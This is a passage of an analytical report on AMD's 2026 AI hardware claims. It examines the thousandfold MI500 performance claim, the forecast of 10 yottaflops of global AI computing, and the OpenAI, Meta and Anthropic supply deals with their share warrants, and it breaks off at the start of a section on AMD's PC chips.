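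The total is the product of three gains: more accelerators, number formats with fewer bits, and faster chips. In the split below, each halving of the number of bits counts as a doubling of speed. The gain from faster chips is what remains when both chips use the same format.

| System and baseline | More accelerators | Smaller format | Faster chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios, FP8 | 9× | 2× | 7.7× | 139× |
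| 256 MI500s, FP8 | 32× | 2× | 15.6× | 1,000× |
| 256 MI500s, FP16 | 32× | 4× | 7.8× | 1,000× |
| 72 MI500s, FP8 | 9× | 2× | 55.6× | 1,000× |
| 72 MI500s, FP16 | 9× | 4× | 27.8× | 1,000× |

At 256, the number of accelerators is the largest single factor under either baseline. Increasing it also costs the customer the most, because each extra accelerator needs its own silicon, memory and power.

The doubling rule is exact for the MI355X. AMD lists eight of them at 20.1 petaflops in FP16, 40.3 in FP8 and 80.5 in FP4. But AMD concentrated on the smaller formats in the MI455X, which is four times as fast in FP8 as in FP16. In FP16, it is only 3.8 times as fast as an MI300X. If the MI500 keeps the same proportions, the FP16 row should show a factor of 32 from more accelerators, 8 from the format and 3.9 from the chip.

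Models that work well in FP4 do gain speed from the smaller format. The MI300X has no FP4 arithmetic, so its owners can't get the same speedup by converting their models. But a customer whose model needs FP8 would get about half of the thousandfold gain, and one who trains in FP16 could get much less.

### Is it fair to compare racks?

Comparing whole systems is reasonable if customers buy and use whole systems. TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* (2026) argues that racks and data centers now determine the performance and cost of AI, and that buyers are planning complete AMD racks. The MI300X platform was also the largest group of accelerators AMD connected with high-speed links in 2023. A model with two trillion parameters doesn't fit on that platform in FP8, so its operator has to spread it over several servers. Such a model benefits from a larger scale-up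 network in a way that the sum of the chips' peak speeds doesn't measure.

But a customer could buy 32 MI300X platforms, which have 256 accelerators in total, and the MI500 system would have only 31 times their combined peak performance. Over four years, a 31-fold gain is about 2.4-fold a year, while a thousandfold gain is 5.6-fold. The smaller rate is a better measure of how quickly AMD's chips are improving, though it also includes the gain from changing the number format.

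The gain is smaller still per watt, which is the more relevant measure for an operator with a fixed supply of electricity. AMD lists a maximum of 750 watts for each MI300X, or 6 kilowatts for the eight on a platform. It hasn't published the MI500's power consumption, but 256 chips at the MI455X's maximum of 2,500 watts would draw 640 kilowatts, about 107 times as much. Peak performance per watt would then rise about ninefold, and the smaller number format would account for a factor of two or four of that.

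Memory is also growing more slowly than arithmetic. An MI300X has 5.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so a Helios rack has about 40 times the bandwidth of the old platform. It has 20 times the memory capacity and, with the FP8 baseline, 139 times the arithmetic throughput. To raise bandwidth a thousandfold as well, each of 256 MI500s would need about 166 terabytes per second, seven times as much as an MI455X, which HBM4E is very unlikely to provide. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text, so most users wouldn't see anything close to the peak gain from the hardware alone.

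The rack comparison therefore fairly describes how much larger AMD's biggest connected system is becoming. It misleads readers who take it as the improvement in a single chip, or in the performance they can buy for a given budget. AMD encouraged that mistake by naming "MI300X GPUs" in the main text of its press release and mentioning the rack and the platform only in the footnote.

### What AMD has said since

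In its July 2026 keynote slides, AMD raised the claim to more than 2,000 times in four years, but it also changed the measure from peak arithmetic in January to inference throughput. The higher number therefore doesn't by itself show bigger advances than AMD had expected, although Günsch, who takes the MI300X as the baseline, sees it as a sign of them.

Throughput is closer to what customers pay for, but it is easier to inflate because it includes software improvements and depends heavily on the chosen response speed. AMD already claims a gain of up to 34 times from the MI355X to the MI455X. If AMD multiplied such figures across generations, the steps from the MI300X to the MI355X and from the MI455X to the MI500 would need to contribute only about 59-fold combined to reach 2,000. The rise from 1,000 to 2,000 is therefore no evidence that AMD has made the MI500 itself faster than it planned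 in January.

AMD has also confirmed that the MI500 will have a larger scale-up network than Helios, with both copper and optical links. Its slides don't give the number of accelerators, but the larger network supports the report of a system with many more than 72. Optical links send signals as light through glass fiber, which carries them much farther than copper can. Helios already needs retimers within a single cabinet, so connections between three cabinets are an obvious place to use fiber. AMD will probably keep copper for shorter distances.

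The optical links could make the MI500 harder to manufacture. Burke points out that AMD hasn't shipped this kind of link in volume before.

The rack for the MI500 will be called Helios 500, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). It will use Verano CPUs and two new networking chips, Como and Monza. In November 2025, AMD planned to use Vulcano, the network card in Helios, so the planned networking has since moved forward a generation.

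AMD plans to release the MI600 in 2028, in a rack called Helios 600 with Ferrara CPUs, based on the Zen 7 core design, and networking chips named Palma and Levanzo. Günsch lists the MI600's architecture as "CDNA Next", a placeholder, and says AMD hasn't yet provided further details. The AnandTech thread quotes a July 2025 news report in which Michael Resch, the director of the computing center HLRS, said he was interested in the MI500 and MI600. He was discussing the successor to Herder, the center's planned MI430X supercomputer.

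## Will the world need 10 yottaflops of computing?

The world's AI computing capacity will probably reach several yottaflops by the end of 2030. Reaching 10 would take either faster progress in chips or more money than AMD expects customers to spend. In 2026 capacity grew at about the pace needed to meet the forecast, but the industry would have to keep that up for four more years.

### What Su forecast

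Su forecast more than 10 yottaflops of computing within five years, up from more than 100 zettaflops in 2025 and about one zettaflop in 2022, according to Rev. She gave no date for the rise from one billion AI users to over five billion. AMD's blog post the next day, *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* (2026), instead starts from "nearly" 100 zettaflops and ends "well into the tens of yottaflops".

Neither version names a number format, and the amount of hardware needed depends heavily on the format. Reaching 10 yottaflops would take 3.4 million Helios racks in FP4, 6.9 million in FP8 and almost 28 million in FP16. AMD also doesn't say whether it counts peak or used capacity, but it almost certainly means peak, since nobody measures how much arithmetic the world's chips do.

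It is also unclear which machines count toward the 10 yottaflops. AMD's post argues for AI hardware in PCs, cars and robots as well as data centers, but small devices would hardly change the total. A hundred million PCs that each do 50 trillion operations a second would add 5 zettaflops, or 0.05% of the target.

If the number of users grows fivefold and total computing a hundredfold, the computing behind each user grows twentyfold. Ten yottaflops shared among five billion people is 2 petaflops each, about the peak 8-bit speed of one H100. The forecast therefore depends much more on heavier use per person than on new users.

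### How much AI computing exists

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales through company accounts and analysts' reports. Its *AI Chip Sales* measures chips in H100-equivalents, based on their peak dense 8-bit performance. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Only 12 to 16 million were running, because operators need three to six months to install new chips.

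At about 1.98 petaflops per H100, that is 40 zettaflops sold and 24 to 32 zettaflops in use. AMD's figure of 100 zettaflops is two and a half times the amount sold.

Different number formats could explain most of the gap. By then, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 accelerators. These chips are two to three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, and rating them in FP4 and the rest in 8-bit raises the total to about 64 zettaflops. Nvidia's peak ratings for sparse calculations are up to twice those for dense ones, so using the sparse ratings might bring the total close to 100 zettaflops.

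AMD's starting point for 2022 looks about right. Epoch AI's sales table for that year adds up to roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.56 zettaflops. The table has gaps and leaves out older chips that were still running.

The chips of 2022 did not support 4-bit (FP4) arithmetic, so if AMD used FP4 for its 2025 figure, some of the hundredfold growth it reported comes from the change of format. By Epoch AI's measure, which uses 8-bit arithmetic throughout, capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year, or 36-fold in three years.

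### How fast capacity has to grow

Su's forecast of a hundredfold increase in five years implies growth of 2.5-fold a year, a marked slowdown from the 4.6-fold a year of the previous hundredfold increase, which took three years.

The recent data fit the slower rate well. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year.

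There are some signs of a further slowdown. Epoch AI says they aren't statistically significant and may just reflect a lull between chip generations, since its data don't yet include sales of Nvidia's Rubin.

Small differences in growth rate lead to large differences in total computing power over five years. The table starts from Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 13 million were sold in 2025. It assumes that no chips retire and that 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit.

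| Yearly growth in computing power sold | Growth of total capacity, 2025–2030 | 8-bit peak in 2030 | 4-bit peak in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 14× | 0.6 yottaflops | 1.1 yottaflops |
| 2× | 42× | 1.7 yottaflops | 3.4 yottaflops |
| 2.5× | 108× | 4.3 yottaflops | 8.6 yottaflops |
| 3× | 243× | 9.6 yottaflops | 19 yottaflops |

If sales keep growing at the recent rate, AMD's forecast of a hundredfold increase will be right, and its figure of 10 yottaflops will be nearly right if it is measured in FP4. At a growth rate of 2, which would be extraordinary in any other industry, the increase would be less than half as large.

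### What 10 yottaflops would take

Reaching 10 yottaflops in FP4 would take 3.4 million Helios racks, containing about 250 million MI455X accelerators. At 225 to 245 kilowatts per rack, they would draw 780 to 850 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 500 gigawatts of electricity the United States uses on average. At an estimated $5 million to $5.5 million per rack, they would cost $17 trillion to $19 trillion.

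However, if purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the 10 yottaflops will arrive in 2030, when chips will have improved for four years beyond those in the 2026 racks.

How much computing per dollar will improve is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that it rises by about 30% a year over the long run. In 2025, installed computing power grew 2.7-fold while the largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by 70%, so the gain that year may have been closer to 60%, though these two figures don't cover exactly the same buyers.

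Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electric power has doubled every ten months. These rates suggest that computing per watt has grown about 40% a year.

| Systems bought from 2026 to 2030 | Power of the racks | Price of the racks |
|---|---|---|
| Helios only | 780–850 GW | $17–19 trillion |
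| 40% better per watt and 30% better per dollar each year | 260–290 GW | $7–8 trillion |
| 40% better per watt and 60% better per dollar each year | 260–290 GW | $4–4.4 trillion |

These gains may be harder to repeat than they look, because part of the past improvement came from smaller number formats, which have little room to shrink below four bits.

The racks are also only part of the cost. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. If sales grew 2.5-fold that year, the new capacity would cost $230 billion to $250 billion at Helios prices, about a quarter of the $1 trillion.

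The rest presumably goes to land, buildings, power equipment, more expensive chips and sites that will open later. If the ratio stayed the same, 10 yottaflops would cost $16 trillion to $32 trillion. Spread over five years and five billion users, that is $640 to $1,280 per user per year. Businesses would have to pay most of it, because few of the users could afford that much.

### The case for that much demand

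Brockman pointed on stage to the growing use of agents. He also said he would love to have a GPU working in the background for every person in the world, but that no one has a plan to build billions of them. One H100 for each of eight billion people would provide 16 yottaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, and one MI455X each would provide more than 300 in FP4. Both totals exceed the 10 yottaflops in Su's forecast.

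Agents use a lot of computing partly because they read so much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how fast all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is more typical of a coding agent deep in a project, that falls to 500 million, so the same amount of output needs 40 times as many chips.

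Epoch AI compared this supply with a rough estimate of demand. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and some Apple engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 a day on AI. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest inputs, this could exceed what the chips can supply, even without counting people who aren't software engineers. But Apple's figure is a spending limit rather than measured use, and engineers at rich technology companies aren't typical.

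The growth rates are probably more informative than the levels. The number of tokens processed has been rising about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, while Epoch AI estimates that supply for a fixed model grows 3.4-fold. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because tokens from small models need much less computing than tokens from large ones. Still, the hourly price of renting an accelerator rose about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that demand was growing faster than supply.

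AMD also expects more demand from models that process video, speech and sensor data. This is reasonable, since a video model has to produce many images for every second of video. But AMD's post gives no estimate of the computing needed for video, agents or any other use, so it supports the forecast that demand will grow but not the figure of 10 yottaflops.

### Does cheaper AI need fewer chips?

If the cost of a task falls to a tenth, total computing falls only if people run fewer than ten times as many tasks. Some work has a natural limit, since a company with a thousand invoices doesn't need to read them twice because reading has become cheaper. But a software team that might pay $10 for an AI review of its most important changes could review every change several times at 10 cents.

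So far the second effect has been stronger. Models and chips have become much more efficient, yet operators have bought more chips every year and paid more to rent them. Epoch AI notes that efficiency makes old uses cheaper and new ones affordable. Agents should prolong this effect because they don't need a person to read everything they write. It will weaken once the remaining tasks cost customers more than they are worth, and nobody knows when that will be.

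Efficiency weakens the link between useful work and yottaflops. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The paper explains that the two grew at different rates because inference speed also depends on memory and on the connections between chips.

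If the two rates kept that ratio for five years, the world could run a hundred times as many agents with only about six times as much peak arithmetic. One year is far too short to establish such a trend, but the calculation shows that useful AI work could grow a hundredfold well before the world has 10 yottaflops.

### Power, memory and money

Electricity is more of a construction problem than a cost problem. Drawing 275 gigawatts all year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $170 billion, much less than the hardware. But the power plants, transmission lines and transformers would have to be in place first.

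Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If that share held, American data centers would need around 200 gigawatts for these racks, equal to 40% of the country's current average electricity use, plus more for cooling. Residents worried about electricity bills, water and noise can also delay or stop projects.

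Memory and packaging could limit production sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced chip packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic chips. Manufacturers can therefore make more logic chips for AI by making fewer for phones and PCs. But AI already uses nearly all the HBM and advanced packaging, so manufacturers have to build new factories to supply more of either.

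Prices already reflect the pressure. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. The 250 million MI455X chips would need 3 billion stacks of HBM4. Designers could use less HBM for each yottaflop, but text generation would then gain little from the extra arithmetic.

Money is the most uncertain limit. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to cover the difference. In August, after studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI companies.

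The problem gets harder each year because the spending required grows. AI investment near $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's economic output. If computing per dollar improves 30% a year, spending must nearly double every year for capacity sales to grow 2.5-fold a year, and it would reach almost $14 trillion in 2030. If computing per dollar improves 60% a year, spending would reach about $6 trillion. Either amount is hard to imagine unless AI has begun to speed up economic growth considerably.

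### AMD's market forecasts

AMD sells the kind of chips it forecasts the world will need, so it gains if customers and investors believe the forecast. That is a reason to compare the forecast with what AMD expects people to spend, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

AMD has raised those expectations quickly. In June 2025, Su put the future market for accelerators alone at $500 billion. Five months later, she forecast a market of more than $1 trillion by 2030 for AMD's data-center products, including CPUs and networking, according to CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share*. By July 2026, the forecast was $2 trillion for the whole computing market, which was $365 billion in 2025, The Straits Times reported. This latest forecast may cover more than the $1 trillion one did.

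| Date of AMD's estimate | Market | Size in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Data-center chips and networking | More than $1 trillion |
| May 2026 | Server CPUs | $120 billion or more |
| July 2026 | Server CPUs | $220 billion |
| July 2026 | Accelerators | $1.4 trillion |
| July 2026 | All computing | $2 trillion |

AMD's estimate for the CPU market nearly doubled in under three months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The $120 Billion Growth Driver Sitting Inside AMD’s AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that in May AMD forecast growth of at least 35% a year, up from about 18%. GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year* puts the July forecast at more than 50%. Both forecasts start from a market of roughly $27 billion to $29 billion in 2025, so AMD changed only the growth rate. Because the estimate changed so much so quickly, it is better read as AMD's current outlook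 than as a measurement.

Other companies' forecasts are both lower and higher than AMD's. The market research firm IDC expects AI infrastructure spending to pass $1 trillion in 2029, up from $318 billion in 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. AMD's forecast implies about $1.4 trillion in 2029. Nvidia said in August 2025 that the AI infrastructure market would reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion by the end of the decade. Like AMD, Nvidia sells products in the market it is forecasting, and the three companies may be counting different things.

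AMD's market forecast is hard to reconcile with its yottaflop forecast. GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030* puts accelerator sales at $200 billion in 2025, so AMD expects them to grow sevenfold by 2030. For total computing capacity to grow a hundredfold with that spending, each dollar would have to buy about 65% more computing every year.

Total capacity would grow 36-fold at 30% more a year, and 85-fold at 60% more. Starting from AMD's own figure of 100 zettaflops, it would reach between 3.6 and 8.5 yottaflops by the end of 2030.

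## What did OpenAI agree to buy, and on what terms?

In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying one gigawatt of AMD accelerators and made plans to buy up to six. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each if certain conditions are met. OpenAI earns the last of these shares only if AMD's share price reaches $600, at which price all 160 million would be worth $96 billion.

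The gigawatts measure the electric power of the data centers the chips fill. One gigawatt can run about 4,100 to 4,400 Helios racks, or roughly 300,000 accelerators, if none of it goes to cooling.

### What Brockman said on stage

Greg Brockman spent much of his conversation with Su on OpenAI's shortage of computing power. According to Rev, he said OpenAI's revenue had tripled every year along with its computing capacity, and that the company was holding back features and models because it lacked the chips to run them. He also expected countries' economic growth to depend on how much computing they have.

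Brockman then said chip designers have to balance two kinds of work. When a person is waiting, the answer should come quickly. Agents working in the background can take longer, but there will be far more of them, so total output matters most. He illustrated this with a slide that ChatGPT had researched and drawn about the balance of resources in successive AMD accelerators.

Su said that OpenAI had helped shape the MI455X, and she attributed a lot of the chip and of Helios to feedback from the two companies' engineers working together. Neither she nor Brockman named a feature that came from OpenAI.

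The claim is plausible, since AMD says the collaboration began with the MI300X. But AMD published the main specifications of Helios in June 2025, four months before the agreement, so any large influence came before June. Meta also contributed to the MI450 design, according to Khaleej Times' *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta*. OpenAI was probably one of several customers whose wishes AMD considered.

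### The agreement of October 2025

AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to the US securities regulator, sets out the main terms. OpenAI is committed to only the first of six gigawatts, and can stop there if it gives up the shares it would have earned with the rest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and AMD announce multibillion dollar partnership* described it as committed to all six.

The first gigawatt consists of MI450-series accelerators, due for delivery from the second half of 2026. Later gigawatts can use newer chips. OpenAI doesn't have to buy the chips itself. Purchases by approved third parties also count, so a cloud company can buy the racks and rent them to OpenAI.

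AMD hasn't published the price. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD valued each gigawatt at tens of billions of dollars. VectorShift's *2025 Q3 summary* reports that AMD said on its next earnings call that the deal could bring in well over $100 billion in the next few years. If that covers all six gigawatts, each gigawatt would be worth at least $16.7 billion to AMD.

### How the warrant works

OpenAI earns the shares in batches, and each batch goes through the same steps:

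1. OpenAI, or a company buying for it, reaches a purchase milestone. The first is the delivery of one gigawatt, and the last is the purchase of six.
2. AMD's stock reaches the price target for that batch. The targets rise to $600 for the last one. The shares then vest, which means that OpenAI has earned them.
3. OpenAI fulfills certain technical and commercial conditions and can then buy the shares.
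4. OpenAI pays one cent per share, or $1.6 million for all 160 million. It can also pay by giving up some of the shares, which at a price of $600 would cost it only 2,667 of them.

After that, OpenAI can keep the shares or sell them, within some limits. The warrant expires on October 5, 2030, and OpenAI loses any shares it hasn't earned by then. It would also lose them if AMD ended the supply agreement early for cause.

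AMD redacted the vesting schedule and the conditions in the public version, so outsiders don't know how many shares come with the first gigawatt or what stock price the earlier batches require.

If exercised in full, the warrant would give OpenAI 8.9% of AMD, because AMD would add 160 million new shares to the 1,631 million that existed in April 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). News reports often call the warrant a 10% stake, which is close to the 9.8% that the new shares equal as a proportion of the existing ones.

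### Can the rebate exceed the price?

At $600 a share, the full warrant is worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each of the six gigawatts. SemiAnalysis says the resulting rebate can reach about 105% of the price, which is correct if AMD charges about $15.2 billion per gigawatt. If AMD charges $20 billion, the stock would have to reach almost $790 for the same percentage rebate.

The true price per gigawatt is probably somewhat higher than $15.2 billion. AMD's forecast of well over $100 billion implies a rebate of at most 96% at a share price of $600. At the estimated $5 million to $5.5 million per Helios rack, a gigawatt would cost $20 billion to $24 billion, and the rebate would be 67% to 80%. The percentage would be higher if AMD receives only part of the rack price, because other companies build the racks, or if some of each gigawatt goes to cooling. A rebate of 105% is therefore possible,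 but near the top of the plausible range.

The discount is much more generous than it first looked because AMD paid it in its own shares, which have since risen a lot. The table shows the warrant's value at three share prices, as if OpenAI had earned all 160 million shares. The first is the closing price on June 27, 2025, which AMD (2026) gives in its annual report, and the second is the approximate price in late November 2026.

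| AMD share price | Value of the warrant | Value per gigawatt | Rebate if a gigawatt costs $15.2 billion | If it costs $20 billion | If it costs $24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $143.81 | $23 billion | $3.8 billion | 25% | 19% | 16% |
| $454 | $73 billion | $12.1 billion | 80% | 61% | 50% |
| $600 | $96 billion | $16 billion | 105% | 80% | 67% |

The late-November figure comes from Scott (2026), *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion*. The figure overstates what OpenAI could collect at that price, because the last batch doesn't vest until the stock reaches $600.

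Even a rebate of 105% wouldn't make the chips free in practice. OpenAI, or its cloud provider, has to pay for them first and may wait years for the shares. If AMD's stock stays below a target, OpenAI doesn't get the shares tied to that target, however many accelerators it has bought. Selling tens of millions of shares could also push the price down.

### Who pays for the rebate

AMD's shareholders bear the cost. The company receives the full price in cash, but each existing share then represents a smaller part of AMD. For shareholders to break even, the agreement has to make AMD as a whole at least 9.8% more valuable than it would otherwise have been. Meta has a warrant of the same size, so the two agreements together have to add at least 19.6%.

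The price targets don't guarantee this, because AMD's stock can rise for reasons unrelated to OpenAI, such as demand for server CPUs or general enthusiasm for AI companies. In that case, shareholders give up part of a gain they would have had anyway.

AMD first recorded a significant cost for the warrants in the third quarter of 2026. Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, reports that AMD booked a charge of $1,097 million, or 66 cents per share, because deliveries under the two agreements were starting. The charge involved no cash, but it reduced AMD's earnings under standard accounting rules by almost a third, from $2.12 to $1.46 per share.

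AMD leaves the charge out of its adjusted earnings, which were $2.09 per share. Companies often exclude costs they consider unusual or that don't involve cash. But excluding this one makes AMD's earnings look better than they are, because the warrant is part of what AMD pays for sales that the adjusted figures include. AMD and OpenAI agree in the warrant's tax clause to treat it as a sales discount.

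The charges will probably grow as AMD delivers more racks. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) describes the charge as a fair-value adjustment. If AMD keeps updating that value, a rising share price will also increase the charges.

### The agreements with Meta and Anthropic

Meta signed a very similar agreement in February 2026. According to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Meta made a binding commitment to buy one gigawatt and received a warrant for 160 million shares at one cent each, which it earns in full by buying six gigawatts. The share-price targets again rise to $600. Unlike in OpenAI's agreement, third-party purchases count only if the chips are for Meta's sole benefit.

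Parameter's *AMD lands biggest AI deal yet with Meta Platforms* values the deal at more than $100 billion over five years and says Meta will keep buying from Nvidia. According to Khaleej Times, Meta's first gigawatt uses a custom accelerator, and the deal includes two generations of AMD's CPUs.

In its deal with Anthropic, AMD would be the one taking a stake. In July 2026, AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to two gigawatts of Helios racks and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic "in the future". AMD also agreed to use Anthropic's Claude models widely in its engineering. The announcement mentions no warrant and doesn't state how much of the order is binding.

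| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Maximum order | 6 GW | 6 GW | 2 GW |
| Binding part | 1 GW | 1 GW | Not published |
| First chips | MI450 series | Custom accelerator | MI455X |
| Planned start | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Equity | Warrant for 160 million AMD shares, until October 2030 | Warrant for 160 million AMD shares, until February 2031 | AMD invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

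The Anthropic deal looks much cheaper for AMD's shareholders. At $15 billion to $24 billion per gigawatt, AMD's $5 billion investment is 10% to 17% of the full order, and AMD gets a stake in Anthropic in return. Morningstar's *AMD* describes this as an improvement on the two warrants but notes that the smaller order may have disappointed some investors. Unlike a warrant, the investment requires cash, equal to about 40% of the cash and short-term investments AMD held in March 2026.

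AMD is also only one of Anthropic's suppliers. The Next Web's *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* lists a larger deal with Google and Broadcom, five gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and arrangements with CoreWeave and SpaceX. It compares AMD's investment to Nvidia's investments in companies that buy its chips.

### How far each agreement had got by December 2026

All three companies had their first Helios racks running by early November, although Anthropic's main deployment begins only in 2027.

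OpenAI and Meta almost certainly hadn't earned any shares yet, because AMD hadn't had time to deliver a gigawatt to either. According to Eastmoney, AMD expects its AI revenue to overtake its server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter. If so, and if the other divisions stay at their third-quarter level, AI revenue would be a little over $6 billion that quarter. A gigawatt probably costs at least $15 billion, and AMD has to divide its output among several customers.

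OpenAI has until October 2030, about four years after the first shipments, to buy the full six gigawatts. It would need to buy an average of 1.5 gigawatts, or more than 6,000 racks, a year.

### AMD's share price

AMD's stock traded at just over $200 at the time of the keynote and slipped afterward. It then rose to about $520 by June 2026, when AMD's market value was about $850 billion, according to the data site Boardroom Alpha.

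AMD's stock fell sharply just before the third-quarter results. EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026) gives closing prices of $504.80 on October 30, after a 10.9% drop, and $466.84 on November 2, after a further 7.5% drop. The price had therefore been about $566 on October 29, 6% short of the last target in the warrants. 박 reports that the stock rose about 8% in after-hours trading once the results were out, but it was at about $454 in late November.

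On November 23, AMD registered up to 336.9 million shares for possible resale, and its stock fell further that week, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Extend Losses After Resale Filing* (2026). The registration doesn't create any shares, and investors had known for at least nine months about the two warrants that would account for 320 million of the total. The filing may have reminded them that OpenAI and Meta could one day sell a sixth of the company.

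Even after these falls, the stock was worth about twice as much as at the keynote. It would have to rise another 32% from $454 for the last shares in either warrant to vest.

### The case for this kind of financing

A company that switches from Nvidia to AMD has to adapt its software, prepare its data centers for a different rack and accept the risk that the racks arrive late. The first large customers take on more of this work and risk than later ones, because they find the faults. It is reasonable for AMD to compensate them, and without a record in rack-scale systems, it may have no other way to win such orders.

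Large orders also help AMD get supplies. TSMC and the memory makers plan their factories years ahead, and they are more likely to reserve capacity for AMD if it can show them a binding one-gigawatt order.

Paying OpenAI in shares has some advantages for AMD over a price cut. AMD keeps its cash, which it needs for memory and other parts, and issues the shares only if OpenAI buys the chips and AMD's stock rises. OpenAI also gains when AMD does well, including from sales to other customers, so it has more reason to help improve AMD's software than if it had only received a lower price.

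Later events partly support this argument. Anthropic placed a gigawatt-scale order nine months after OpenAI did and received no warrant, perhaps partly because OpenAI and Meta had already committed to Helios. But by then accelerators were scarce and Anthropic was buying from almost everyone, so it might have bought from AMD anyway. That also makes it unclear whether AMD needed to offer Meta such generous terms in February.

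### The case against it

The rebates make it hard to tell how much customers want AMD's chips. In its agreement with OpenAI, AMD calls the warrant a "material inducement" to sign. A buyer that expects to get back half of the price or more through a warrant may choose an accelerator it would reject at full price. AMD's sales to OpenAI and Meta are therefore weak evidence that Helios can compete with Nvidia's racks. Orders from companies without warrants, such as Vultr's $1.2 billion order, are better evidence, though these orders are much smaller.

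AMD is also becoming dependent on a few buyers. Its forecasts imply revenue of about $94 billion in 2027. If it delivers the roughly three gigawatts planned for that year at $15 billion per gigawatt, it will bring in $45 billion, almost half of the total. Most of that would presumably come from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Demand may also be more concentrated than the customer list suggests, because a cloud company such as Oracle can buy Helios racks to rent to OpenAI.

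OpenAI is the riskiest of the large customers because it loses so much money. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its revenue had almost tripled in a year, but growth may have stalled since. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly.

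A gigawatt of AMD's systems costs $15 billion to $24 billion, as much as OpenAI takes in over four and a half to seven months at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI therefore depends on investors, lenders or cloud companies to pay for the hardware. Renting from a cloud company spreads the cost over several years, but the cloud company has to trust that OpenAI will be able to pay. Meta is a much safer customer because it has a large, profitable advertising business.

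The warrants could make a downturn worse for AMD. If its stock fell, the warrants would be worth less as a rebate, and OpenAI would have less reason to buy a second gigawatt. Investors would then expect lower sales and might push the stock down further. A rising stock has the opposite effect, so some of the demand AMD sees while its stock is rising may disappear if the stock falls.

AMD has to order parts long before its customers pay. Its inventory grew from $7.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $11.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because it was preparing for data-center sales. If OpenAI bought less than planned, AMD could probably sell the accelerators to someone else as long as chips were scarce. Selling them would be much harder if demand for AI fell everywhere at once, which is also when OpenAI would be most likely to cut its orders.

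## What did AMD announce for PCs and embedded devices?

For PCs, AMD announced a modest update of its laptop chips, two smaller versions of its largest PC chip, and the Ryzen AI Halo, a small desktop computer for AI developers. It also introduced a line of embedded chips, which go inside cars, medical devices and other machines. The Halo reached stores in July 2026 for $3,999. Su had promised that PCs with the Halo's chip would produce up to 1.7 times as many tokens per second per dollar as Nvidia's DGX Spark, but the Halo's advantage is much smaller at best, and in many tests the Spark is the better value.

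### Why run AI on a PC?

Most people use AI through a cloud service, which can run far larger models than a PC can. But when a model runs locally, private documents stay on the machine, answers don't depend on a network connection, and the owner pays no fee per token. A law firm could search its clients' contracts this way without sending them to another company. AMD (2026) adds that developers can modify a local model and avoid a provider's usage limits.

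The main drawback of local models is their lower quality. AMD's example is GPT-OSS 120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. It scores around 80% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, and OpenAI describes it as nearly equal to o4-mini, one of its smaller cloud models at the time. By late 2026 the best cloud models were far ahead of both. A local model makes most sense when the data is sensitive and the task doesn't need the best model, or when there is no internet connection.

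### How the CPU, GPU and NPU divide the work

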